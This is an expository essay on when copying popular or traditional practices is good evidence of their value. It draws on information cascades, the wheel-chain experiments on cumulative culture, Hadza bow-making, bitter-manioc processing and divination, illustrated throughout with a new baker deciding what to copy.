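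In a simplified version with 50 rounds, one player is very skilled and wins 70% of the time, regardless of her past results. Her chance of winning every round is about one in 56 million. Another player has average skill and an even chance of winning the first round, but after each win his chance of winning the next is 95%. He has about a 4% chance of a perfect record, though he could just as easily have lost the first round and gone on losing. Someone who looks only at perfect records will therefore find many players like him and almost none like her, since she will usually win about 35 rounds. Denrell writes on his website that extreme performance is a sign of strong rich-get-richer dynamics, not of exceptional skill.

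Selection also makes success harder to interpret. *A normative theory of luck* (2023), an article on when success misleads, points out that each round of competition removes the least skilled, so those who remain are more alike. By the final round everyone is good, and small differences in luck can decide who wins.

The article also gives evidence from 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 charted, on average, no higher than between 40th and 45th with their next single. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th could expect their next single to do better than that. Earnings may follow a similar pattern, since one recent study found that the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less.

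Neither result measures skill directly. A follow-up single may do badly because listeners are tired of the act, and cognitive ability is only one of the things employers pay for. The model also doesn't imply that people should always copy the second best. In later work on a different reinforcing process, Denrell and Liu found the dip in quality among moderately successful people instead of at the top. And the best performers may still be more skilled than most people, so copying them may be a reasonable choice for a beginner.

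The new baker can apply this by asking how the most famous bakery in town became famous. If its owner wins a blind tasting every year, each win is new evidence that the bread is good. If the bakery once appeared on television and has had a queue outside ever since, the new baker can't reproduce the television appearance by copying the recipe.

### How a crowd can know as little as two people

She might instead copy a practice because nearly every baker in town has adopted it. But popularity can mislead even when the people who adopted the practice are careful. For instance, patients waiting for a transplant have refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

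In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of how this happens among perfectly rational people. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the second model with people who decide one after another. Here they are bakers deciding whether to switch to a new yeast. Before any testing, the new yeast is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each baker has done a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. Bakers can see what earlier bakers chose, but not their test results.

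Ann decides first and has only her own test to go on, so she adopts the yeast if the test was favourable. Anyone who sees her choice can infer her result.

Bob decides second. If his test agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two tests cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both adopted the yeast. She knows that Ann's test was favourable and that Bob's probably was, although he may have tossed a coin. Even if her own test was unfavourable, the combined evidence gives a five in nine chance that the yeast is better, so she adopts it. She would also adopt it after a favourable test, so her test makes no difference to what she does.

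Dan realises this, so he can't learn anything about Carol's test from her choice. He therefore knows only as much about the yeast as she did and makes the same decision, as does every baker after him. From Carol onwards, they are all in an information cascade. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the yeast, everyone after them would have rejected it. If they had made opposite choices, their tests would have cancelled out and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann.

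Suppose the yeast is better. Ann has a 2/3 chance of adopting it. If she does, Bob has a 5/6 chance of adopting it too, which is the 2/3 chance of a favourable test plus half of the remaining 1/3. The chance that both adopt is therefore 5/9, and the chance that both reject is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the next two bakers start again with the same odds. Correct cascades outnumber wrong ones by five to two, so the herd ends up wrong two times in seven, or about 29% of the time.

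A baker who relied only on her own test would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd helps her very little. The other bakers' test results stay private. If 101 bakers published their results and everybody went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

A thousand bakers who use the yeast after such a start are no better evidence than Ann and Bob were. If one new unfavourable test, as reliable as any baker's own, became public, the next baker whose own test was unfavourable would reject the yeast. This fragility may help explain why medical fads can collapse as quickly as they spread.

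Having an expert choose first can even make the herd less accurate. Suppose Ann's test is right 68% of the time and everyone else's is still right two times in three. Bob and everyone after him now have reason to follow Ann, whatever their own tests show. The herd is then right 68% of the time, down from 71% when her test was only as accurate as theirs. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders.

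The problem is even worse if tests cost anything. Once Ann has chosen, Bob's test could at most leave him undecided, so he has no reason to pay for it. Neither does anyone after him, so the whole town follows Ann's test.

Banerjee's model has a whole range of options instead of two, and only one gives a return. Some people have a tip, which is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. An option close to the right one returns nothing, so a person who copies takes exactly the option someone else chose, without adjusting it towards her own tip. Here too, an early mistake can lead everyone to choose the same wrong option.

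### Whether real people behave like this

Real people trust their own evidence more than Carol does. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments on games of this kind. When players would have done better to go against their own information and follow others, they usually didn't. On average they gave up their own view only when the odds against it were worse than two to one, although anything worse than even should have been enough. A later analysis of more data found the same tendency, but weaker.

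This stubbornness costs the players money, but it helps those who choose after them, because they can learn more from a choice that reflects the chooser's own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar benefit from overconfident people. If Bob always trusts his own test when it conflicts with Ann's choice, Carol can infer both test results from their choices, and she and everyone after her do better on average.

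People also make the opposite error of treating choices as independent when they are not. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker tested this with a game in which people chose in groups of four, after seeing the choices of earlier groups. Everyone in the second group saw the same four choices from the first group, so their own choices partly repeated those. Players in later groups tended to count these repetitions as new evidence. They would have done better on average by ignoring everyone else.

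*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging result. Participants guessed whether an urn of ten balls held six red and four green, or the reverse. They played in groups of eight for 20 rounds, and each person got a new draw from the urn in every round. In one version of the game they could see everyone's draws, and in another they could also see everyone's earlier guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn and could have led people to copy each other's mistakes, but participants who saw them were right more often. They relied on other people's guesses mainly when the draws were almost evenly split and the majority colour was hard to work out.

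Other people's choices can therefore be useful as a second opinion on evidence that everyone has. The conditions were favourable, though, because the draws stayed public and new ones kept arriving, so everyone could still see the evidence even if people copied each other. In another version, people saw everyone's guesses but only their own draws. They still did better than people who played alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four.

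### What makes numbers worth counting

If the first nine bakers had each decided without seeing what the others did, a tenth who followed the majority would have been right about 86% of the time, compared with 71% in the cascade. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that a crowd can avoid wrong cascades even if its members only occasionally ignore everyone else and act on their own information. In the best arrangement, they do this less and less often, so the hundredth person does it about a tenth as often as the tenth. Each person who does it accepts a somewhat lower chance of being right in order to help those who come later.

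The new baker needs to find out whether the existing users took up the practice independently. She could ask a few of them what made them start. If most of them name the same bakery or magazine article, she should count them as little more than one user. A practice is much better supported if bakers in several towns arrived at it without any contact with each other. Researchers once ran several separate online music markets in which people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded, and different songs often became popular in different markets. A song that did well in all of them would have been a safer choice than one with a huge lead in a single market.

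Whether people started a practice independently matters less if they can see each other's results. Ann may have adopted the yeast because of a misleading test, but after a month of flat loaves the other bakers will notice. When results are visible, a whole town can keep the best of several practices, as the agents in Rendell's tournament did.

Seeing other people's results doesn't guarantee that a group will settle on the best practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with two actions whose results everyone can see once somebody tries them. The first yields 1. The second would yield 2, but before trying it people know only that it could gain 2 or lose 2, and the early evidence is against it. They settle on the first action and never discover that the second is twice as good. If results are noisy, a group can even try both several times and settle on the worse one. A good record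 for the popular practice is evidence that it beats doing nothing, but not that it beats alternatives nobody has tried.

People who decided against a practice are much harder to see than people who adopted it. You can easily find out how many cars of a certain model are on the road, but not how many buyers considered one and decided against it. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model in which people see only the number of adopters, not how many people faced the choice before them. In a large population, everyone then ends up adopting, whether or not the practice is any good. If people know roughly how many others chose before them, they can take a small number of adopters as a bad sign, and the crowd can also settle on rejection.

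People who tried a practice and gave it up are often the best ones to ask about it, because they saw its results. Suppose 30 bakers in a region use a certain starter, a live culture that needs a lot of care. Suppose also that about 80% of bakers who try the starter keep using it if it is worth the trouble, and about 30% do if it isn't. The 30 current users are then strong evidence for the starter if 40 bakers have tried it, but strong evidence against it if 100 have.

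The new baker should still ask the other 70 why they stopped. Some may have moved away or sold their shops. Others may have had one bad week at the start and never gone back, a bias Denrell has studied as the hot stove effect. People avoid whatever first went badly for them, so they don't see the later results that might have changed their minds. A baker who gave up after two batches can tell her much less than one who kept the starter going for a year and then threw it out.

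## Asking whether the practice could have improved without being understood

The baker who has kept a starter going for years may understand it no better than the one who threw it out after two batches. If only people who understood a practice could make it good, the experienced baker's ignorance would be a strong reason not to copy him, unless someone before him had known more. It is a weaker reason if a practice can improve without any of its users knowing why it works.

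Scholars of human evolution disagree about how often practices improve without being understood. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes two camps. Supporters of the "cognitive niche" hypothesis think people came to have bows, houses and kayaks because they are unusually good at planning and working out causes. Supporters of the "cultural niche" hypothesis think even early tools were too intricate for any one person to design, and came from small changes that people kept over many generations, often without knowing why the changes helped.

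### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who also ran the totem-pole experiment, published a test of the second idea with Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could set at any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements.

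The speed of such a wheel depends on how easily it spins and how good a push it gets at the start. It spins more easily with its weights close to the axle but gets a better push with the top and downhill weights further out, so the fastest arrangement is a compromise.

The students worked in 14 chains of five and never met. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The team paid students for their own speeds and for how well the next student did, which gave them a reason to make their last two arrangements good.

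On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains had closed more than 70% of the gap in four handovers.

After the five attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested whether the student understood the effect of keeping the weights close to the axle, and the other five tested understanding of the push at the start. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers out of ten, and the fifth students about 4.5. Although the wheels had become much faster, the fifth students could predict a wheel's speed no better than the first.

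Derex overstated the results in telling Scientific American that the students "had no clue about why it works." They scored above the 3.3 points expected from guessing among three answers, so they knew something about wheels when they finished. The experiment found no growth in that knowledge across generations. The estimated change per generation was close to zero, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.25 points, so a rise of one point over the whole chain would still fit the data.

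### Passing on a theory with the wheel

Derex's team ran 14 more chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next one, completing the sentence "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". Speeds rose at about the same rate as in the chains without theories, even though a correct theory should help the next student choose which arrangements to try first. Understanding again barely changed, although the last students did slightly better on the test if they had inherited a theory.

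The theories were mostly poor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about keeping the weights near the axle and 17 a theory about the push at the start. Only six received one that covered both, and the other 18 got something irrelevant.

Inheriting a partial theory changed what students tried. Those who had read that the weights should stay close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They did better than other students on test questions about the weights' distance from the axle and worse on questions about balance. Students who inherited the other half of the theory showed the reverse pattern. With only two effects to learn, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. If there were twenty effects, a student who focused on one would probably lose more than she gained.

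A practice can therefore be good even if the explanation given for it is wrong. Kevin Laland, a biologist who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that people often invent "spurious and scientifically unfounded explanations" for what they do. If the new baker's employer had told her that the cold lets the dough forget the mixing, she would have had good reason to ignore the explanation but not to stop resting the dough.

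### Replications in which understanding rose

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, was writing an article in favour of the opposite view when the results came out. He and his colleagues suspected that the test had hidden the students' *technical reasoning*, by which they mean working out how physical objects will behave. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an insider's account of the replication that followed, explains that "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who assumed that each of the three answers would be right equally often might have chosen it about a third of the time and lost those points whatever they knew.

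This flaw would shrink a rise in understanding but not hide it completely. If students threw away a third of their answers throughout, a true improvement of three points would still appear as an improvement of two.

The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one, and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each without the "no difference" option. They also tested a control group of people who had never worked with the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that both the wheel and people's understanding of it improved over the generations. Longer tests pick up small differences more reliably, so this is good evidence that people in such a chain can learn something about causes. It doesn't establish that the learning made the wheels faster, because people may also understand a wheel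 better after being given a fast one to look at.

*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a follow-up by Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, made copying harder by giving participants partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Participants could reconstruct what was missing by reasoning about the wheel, but not by copying blindly. The wheels still got faster, understanding rose again, and the arrangements became more alike over the generations. The team took this convergence as a sign that people were reasoning towards the same good solutions. That is plausible, but fast wheels resemble each other in any case, so merely keeping the faster ones would also make the arrangements more alike.

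### Whether the test measured understanding at all

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third team's version of the wheel experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains of five. The team kept the original ten pairs of wheels but removed the "no difference" answer. Participants in one group were asked to explain their reasoning aloud during the task, and those in another passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Neither change made a clear difference, and wheel speeds rose as they had in Lille and Lyon.

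Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. But the written theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4, improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it trained people to build wheels and then examined them on comparing wheels, a different skill. They argue that the experiment measures only what people do, so it can't settle what goes on in their minds.

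The theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Everyone in Gothenburg after the first generation could read the previous person's theory, so a later participant could write a better one by copying it and adding a phrase. The text could improve as the wheel did, without any writer understanding much more than the one before. The fifth participants, who knew that nobody would read their theories, wrote worse ones than the fourth.

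Part of the dispute is about words. The psychologist Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, describes a "California school", which explains human success by faithful copying without much insight, and a "Paris school", which thinks learners reconstruct and interpret what they see. She credits Osiurak's side with at least trying to define causal understanding. Its definition distinguishes association, which links observable events, from technical reasoning, which involves unobservable things such as forces. But she thinks Osiurak's side hasn't shown that technical reasoning is a special way of thinking rather than ordinary reasoning about physical things. She also faults the California school for defining copying only by its inputs and outputs, without explaining the mental process between them.

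A student in Lille might move the top weight outwards, see the wheel speed up, and move it further. She has noticed a regularity and used it without knowing what a moment of inertia is. One researcher could count this as causal understanding and another as trial and error, even if both had watched her do it.

Still, Olivier Morin, another outside researcher, admired the Lille experiment but told Scientific American that learners "do not tinker at random". The students tended to avoid arrangements that would slow the wheel in both ways at once. They needed some guidance, because a whole chain had only 25 attempts, enough to try about one in 800 of the possible arrangements. In simpler crafts, people may rely mostly on reasoning. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, an experiment in which people made baskets, argues that reasoning about causes lets beginners plan and build a basket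 at all, though it notes that people can't easily work out how a finished object was made if its construction is opaque.

### Improvement with nothing to understand

In a later study, *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex avoided the question of what people understand by building a task with nothing to understand. They put 450 people recruited online into chains of five, with 30 chains in each of three versions of the task. In one version, people adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In another, they moved four unlabelled sliders, and each setting paid exactly what the matching wheel would have earned. In the last, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among all the slider settings. Each setting still paid the same amount every time within a chain, but people couldn't use one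 setting's payoff to predict those of its neighbours.

Payoffs rose from one generation to the next in all three versions. In the shuffled version, where no one could have reasoned their way to a better setting, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation (95% interval 0.6 to 2.0) on a scale from 0 to 40 pence.

In a simplified example, the improvement comes from handing on the best setting found so far. Suppose each setting is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 points. The first person tries four settings and hands on the best, which scores 80 on average. The second person tries four more and hands on the best of all eight, which averages about 89. If the next people do the same, the fifth hands on a setting that averages about 95. If nobody handed anything on, each person's best setting would average 80. The gains shrink from about nine points at the first handover to about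 one at the last.

Understanding still helped, since people earned more when the payoffs followed the physics of the wheel, but the first experiment exaggerated the benefit. Beginners tend to set all the sliders at the same distance from the centre, and such settings paid well on the real wheel. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with another 450 people, in which one weight was heavier than the rest and the goal was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping, so symmetrical settings no longer had an advantage. People then earned about 3.9 pence more per attempt when the payoffs followed the physics, roughly as much as the shuffled chains gained by luck over four generations.

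Most of that benefit came in the first three generations. Later, the best settings lay close to ones where the wheel didn't roll, and people with only a rough idea of what to do could no longer tell which small changes were safe. People who knew the task involved a wheel, because they saw it roll, started their search in a more sensible region but earned no more than people who saw only sliders.

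The shuffled sliders show that a practice can improve with no understanding at all. It is harder to say how much understanding has contributed to real crafts. In the encyclopedia entry *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) calls it an open question whether this kind of improvement depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

### Bow-makers who depend on their bows

Few people in these experiments had much reason to care about wheels. Some participants in Gothenburg, who worked at a screen, were surprised to notice a real wheel in the room. The Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, have much more at stake in how their tools work. Hadza men provide most of the meat with bows they make themselves. Boys start imitating their elders' bow-making at about three, and over 95% of men own a bow.

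A bow is hard to improve by reasoning because its features affect each other. Saral and colleagues give the example of adjusting the string to make the arrow faster, which might also add vibration and leave the bow worse overall. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* describes a study published in 2021 in which Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, working with Boyd, tested what the makers know about such effects. They interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps and asked them to predict how small changes would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise.

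One question was about draw weight, the force needed to pull the string. A bow that is harder to pull stores more energy and normally shoots a faster arrow. Another question was about brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow when the bow is not drawn. Its effect is less obvious. A greater brace height usually slows the arrow because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

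The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to get the best performance. Harris still described the Hadza bow as an elegant solution to a very complex problem, since it can kill many kinds of prey in many surroundings.

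These results show that people can make and pass on an excellent tool with partial knowledge of how it works. They are weaker evidence of how the tool became excellent. Earlier makers might have understood more and handed on the design without the reasons, just as bakers could pass down a chemist's recipe without the chemistry. An interview may also miss knowledge that a maker uses while working but has never put into words. Harris doesn't treat the two hypotheses as exclusive. He thinks makers are more likely to have causal knowledge of some parts of the technology than of others.

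### When blind improvement can work

The shuffled sliders gave people nothing to understand, so something else in the set-up must explain the improvement. People tried different settings, immediately learned exactly how well each one did, and could pass a good setting on to someone who could repeat it. A practice can improve without being understood only if people vary it, get quick and measurable results, and keep the better version.

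Variation can come from mistakes and accidents as well as from experiments. A trade that punishes every departure from custom will have little variation, so its practices will stay about as good as they were when the custom began.

People need quicker and clearer results to notice a small improvement than a large one. Suppose resting the dough longer would sell two more loaves a day on average, in a shop where sales typically swing by about ten loaves from one day to the next. A baker who tries one day of each will see the longer rest come out ahead about 56% of the time, barely better than chance. If she compares 100 days of each, the figure rises to 92%. A change that sold 20 more loaves a day would be just as clear after one day of each. People who don't understand a practice can therefore find large improvements easily but may never find small ones. Archers are well placed to find improvements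 because they can see each shot land. *Mechanics of archery among Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2017) reports that Hadza men put slightly more energy into arrows aimed at targets 50 metres away than into those aimed at 15 or 30 metres.

Retention fails easily. In the wheel chains, a student who found a fast arrangement on the second attempt and then tried three worse ones would pass on only the last two. Saral and colleagues think their own chains improved so slowly partly because each generation depended on one person. With several learners, a good version can survive one person's carelessness. Whole populations can lose skills in the same way. Derex mentions Tasmania, where many researchers think population changes led to the loss of complex tools. Retention also depends on whether learners can see how something is done. In the experiment reported in *The foundations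 of the human cultural niche*, players who saw the full recipe for an item could easily make it again, while those with partial information had to guess the missing steps.

The overnight rest meets these conditions. Dough rests for longer or shorter than usual whenever a delivery comes late or an apprentice forgets it. The bread comes out the next morning, and the baker and customers will notice if it is much better or worse. A baker who likes the result can write down the hours and repeat them. Over many years and shops, bakers could arrive at a good resting time without knowing anything about yeast. The new baker should still ask whether her employer has ever changed the hours or just took over the recipe with the shop.

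Suppose he also hangs wet sacks beside the flour store every evening, because bakers have always said that this prevents dust explosions. Say an explosion would otherwise strike one bakery in 1,000 each year, and the sacks halve that risk. A bakery with the sacks would then go 40 years without an explosion 98% of the time, and a bakery without them 96% of the time. As with any rare harm, his own clean record is very weak evidence that the sacks work. If every baker in the region hangs them, he also has no bakeries without them for comparison. Trial and error in single shops could hardly have produced a good rule here. It would have had to come from someone who understood how dust burns, or who had collected accident reports from thousands of bakeries and mills.

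A practice like this may still survive for reasons unrelated to explosions. *Opaque Social Instruments*, an article about symbolic objects in the Ice Age, argues that people can keep copying practices whose purpose they don't understand because the practices help them coordinate. Hanging the sacks might bring the staff together at closing time and get the doors locked. If so, bakers who kept the habit would have been responding to a benefit they could see every evening, and the habit could have become very good at getting the doors locked without making an explosion any less likely.

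## Asking whether a tradition's survival shows that it works

A baker who hangs wet sacks beside his flour store might say that bakers have done it for generations and would have stopped by now if it did nothing. His argument depends on useless habits dying out. Suppose 90 of every 100 useful habits in a trade last for a century. If only 5 of every 100 useless ones last as long, survival is strong evidence that a habit is useful, and should raise an estimate of 20% to 82%. If 60 of every 100 useless ones last, survival should raise the estimate only to 27%.

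Nobody can look these rates up, but she can ask what keeps a practice going and whether it would also keep a useless one going.

### Bitter manioc

Henrich thinks people have often done better by trusting an inherited practice than by thinking for themselves. His main example, which Slate Star Codex also quotes, is manioc, a starchy root also called cassava. It grows well in poor soil, but the bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people who eat them as a staple.

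The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon have eaten bitter manioc for a very long time with no sign of chronic poisoning. They scrape the roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink. The starch and fibre sit for two more days before the women bake them into bread. Grating breaks the root's cells and lets an enzyme turn the poisonous compound into hydrogen cyanide, which then escapes into the air or washes out. The anthropologist Darna Dufour and her colleagues found that the cyanide fell at each stage until very little remained. This work takes about a quarter of a Tukanoan woman's day.

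Much of the traditional procedure for preparing bitter manioc looks unnecessary. Boiling manioc reduces the bitterness and prevents vomiting and diarrhoea, but it leaves enough poison to cause goitre (a swollen neck) and nerve damage after years of eating it. Henrich imagines a mother who concludes that the whole procedure is meant to remove the bitter taste. She finds a quicker way to do that and spends the time she saves on her children. Years later the family falls ill, and she has no reason to connect the illness with her cooking.

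She would have trouble finding the connection even if she looked. Suppose the shortcut raises a person's chance of a goitre within 20 years from 5% to 15%. A family of six that takes the shortcut still has a 38% chance of no goitres, and a family of six that follows every step has a 26% chance of at least one. In a village of 300 people, there would be about 45 cases if everyone took the shortcut and about 15 if everyone followed every step. Somebody might notice that difference, but only if whole villages cooked differently and somebody compared them.

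Henrich concludes that natural selection has favoured people who often trust inherited practices over their own intuitions and experience. He supports this with the history of manioc in Africa. The Portuguese brought the plant to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the methods for processing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem on the continent. Some communities don't process the root at all, and some process it in ways that increase the cyanide. Others have developed methods that work, but these are spreading slowly.

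He also describes a rule in Fiji that pregnant women must not eat shark. The sharks contain chemicals that can cause birth defects, but when anthropologists pressed for a reason, the women eventually said their babies would be born with shark skin. Slate Star Codex draws the extreme conclusion that "for basically all of history, using reason would get you killed."

### What the final rest does for the bread

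In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin agree that one person could hardly have invented the whole process, but they doubt that anyone needs faith to keep following it. The early, laborious steps remove most of the cyanide, and with it the bitterness and the risk of immediate sickness, so cooks have an obvious reason to do them. Only the final resting step seems to need another explanation, and they emailed Dufour to ask whether it changed the taste.

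She replied that it did. The dough ferments as it sits, which gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture. People prefer it that way, and they often comment on how well a particular woman makes bread. She also pointed out that the last steps are "costly in time, but not effort." (Mercier and Morin put the rest after boiling, while in Henrich's description the cooks boil only the liquid, but their argument works either way.)

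If they are right, a Tukanoan cook rests her dough for much the same reason as the new baker's employer does. She finds out within days whether the bread is good, without waiting twenty years to see whether a goitre develops. The practice could then have improved by trial and error even though nobody could see its effect on health.

Mercier and Morin admit a weakness in this explanation. Dufour described the preference for sour bread as cultural, so the Tukanoans may first have rested the dough because everyone else did, and only then learned to like the result. Mercier and Morin suggest giving people from other cultures both kinds of bread to see which they prefer. If people generally preferred the rested bread, that would show that taste could have kept the practice going without conformity.

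### What remains of the example

The African history is also weaker evidence for faith in tradition than it appears. The farmers who took up manioc there received the plant without instructions, so they had no tradition to trust or reject. Henrich invented the sceptical mother who reasons her way out of the Tukanoan method.

Some people who had a good rule broke it because they were hungry. A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's article quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Everybody in the area knew that cassava needed three days of processing, and nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned by it. But the harvest had been terrible, and the government was buying processed cassava at the highest price ever. Poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the fields. Mercier replied that these seemed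 to be acute symptoms, which are much easier to trace than the slow poisoning in Henrich's argument.

A fair comparison would also count what people gain from a shortcut. A family short of food or workers may sensibly accept some risk of illness in twenty years to eat this month. Henrich chose manioc because its harm is slow and hard to see. A general comparison of trust in tradition with people's own judgement would have to include the harmful customs that people reasoned their way out of, just as a fair test of whether early rising helps founders has to include the founders who failed.

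The example shows that a practice can protect people in a way none of them knows about, and that they can lose this protection by dropping a step for sensible reasons, as people did when they adopted maize without its traditional treatment. But it doesn't show how common such practices are among old practices that nobody can explain.

### Testing an oracle without ruling out chance

Henrich has also helped to explain how useless practices survive. He and Ze Hong studied divination, the use of supernatural or magical means to discover hidden things or the future. Most human societies, perhaps all, have practised it.

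Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue that people who use divination mostly want correct answers. Many anthropologists think it serves other purposes, such as calming people or settling disputes. Hong and Henrich's evidence includes four months of fieldwork among the Yi and the Wa, two farming peoples of southwest China. Of the 76 villagers they interviewed, 96% thought some diviners were better than others. Villagers compared consulting several diviners to getting a second opinion from a doctor.

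The Yi even have a procedure for checking a diviner's answer. To find out which animal a sick person should sacrifice, a diviner drops an egg yolk into a bowl of water, stirs it and reads the bubbles. A doubtful client can take the answer to a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the whole process until a favourable sign appears. This procedure can't expose a useless method, because a client who keeps repeating it will eventually get a favourable sign even if the divination doesn't work.

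*Divination* (Hong, 2025) describes a better check, used by the Azande of central Africa and recorded in a classic ethnography. They give poison to a chicken and ask the oracle to kill it if a certain man has committed adultery. If the bird dies, they poison a second one and ask the oracle to spare it if the first verdict was true. Poison that is too strong would kill both birds and poison that is too weak would spare both, so the second test exposes a bad batch. But it doesn't rule out chance. If the poison kills half of all chickens at random, the second bird will survive for half of the men whose first bird died, and their guilty verdicts will be confirmed whether or not they are guilty.

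Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults what percentage of the time divination and magic work. The average answer was 64%, and the most common was around three quarters. Only 9% said never. Age, sex and schooling made no clear difference. The villagers may have understated their belief, because the interviewer was an outsider from the United States and the question could have sounded sceptical.

These answers may be fairly accurate about how often things improved after a ritual. People mostly consult diviners about illness and misfortune, and many illnesses pass without treatment. If 64% of patients get better after a sacrifice, a villager can truthfully report that rate even if 64% would have recovered without it. The mistake would be to credit the sacrifice, just as the new baker would be wrong to credit her loading order with savings that came from the repaired oven door. Hong found that many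 people with little schooling in the region consider a diviner mediocre to good if he correctly predicts the sex of half of unborn babies, which anyone could do by guessing.

### How a population comes to overrate a practice

Hong and Henrich built a simulation to see how such beliefs could last for generations. Each simulated person has some evidence for a practice, α, and some against it, β, and estimates its success rate as α/(α + β). She begins with some of each and adds to them as she hears about other people's results, sees what they do and tries the practice herself. The next generation then learns from hers. In the runs below, the practice succeeds 10% of the time, and nobody asks how often things would have gone well without it.

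The starting values of α and β can strongly affect what someone concludes from the same evidence. Someone who starts with both at 1 and learns of 10 successes in 100 cases ends up with an estimate of 11/102, or about 11%. Someone whose upbringing makes the practice seem plausible might start with an α of 20 and a β of 1. After the same 100 cases, her estimate is 30/121, or about 25%. She would get close to the truth if she lived much longer, but her lifetime is too short, and her daughter starts again with 20 and 1. In the simulations, raising the starting α from 1 to 10 to 20 raised the average belief from 11% to 22% to 34%.

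These starting beliefs can come from intuition as well as from teaching. Hong cites research suggesting that bloodletting lasted for centuries in many parts of the world because people readily imagine illness as something bad inside the body that needs to come out. Doctors kept bleeding patients even though it rarely helped and often harmed them.

People also hear about successes more than failures. Diviners advertise the cases they got right, and their clients remember those better. In a society that relies on diviners, admitting that one was wrong can look like disloyalty. If a practice works 10% of the time and people keep quiet about 60% of failures, 100 uses will produce 10 reports of success and 36 of failure, so it will seem to work 22% of the time. Hong and a colleague found a much larger distortion in Chinese historical texts, where about 90% of recorded predictions of a baby's sex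 were correct. If the diviners were guessing and writers recorded every success, the writers must have left out about eight in nine failures.

The last source of error is inferring what other people believe from what they do. If a cure would be worth ten times a diviner's fee, the break-even rule says it makes sense to consult him at any chance of success above 10%. But someone who sees most of the village paying diviners may conclude that most villagers are convinced, when many of them think a cure is unlikely. People may not even have one settled belief to infer. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *A motley of attitudes* (2026), Ryan McKay and colleagues argue that people turn to magic with a shifting mix of conviction, doubt, imagination and symbolism.

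Misreading behaviour had a small effect by itself. When the benefit was five times the cost, the average belief was 9.2%, slightly below the truth, because few people used the practice and others took this as evidence against it. The average was 14.5% when the benefit was ten times the cost and 13.6% at twenty times. The overestimate grew when people gave more weight to what others did, and could grow further when several of these errors occurred together. Hong and Henrich don't claim to know how much weight real people give to each kind of evidence, so the model shows how a useless practice could survive but doesn't measure how often this happens.

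### Blaming the diviner

The simulated people count every failure they know about against the practice, but real clients often blame a failure on something else. When the Azande oracle gave a wrong verdict, people could say that somebody had used the wrong poison, broken a taboo or interfered by sorcery.

Making such excuses can be rational. Suppose a villager is 90% sure that divination works. She thinks that if it does, half of all diviners are skilled and right 90% of the time, while the rest are frauds who guess and are right half the time. If divination doesn't work, all diviners are guessing. When a diviner gives her a wrong answer, her confidence in divination should fall only from 90% to 84%, because there is a 70% chance that divination works and she met a fraud.

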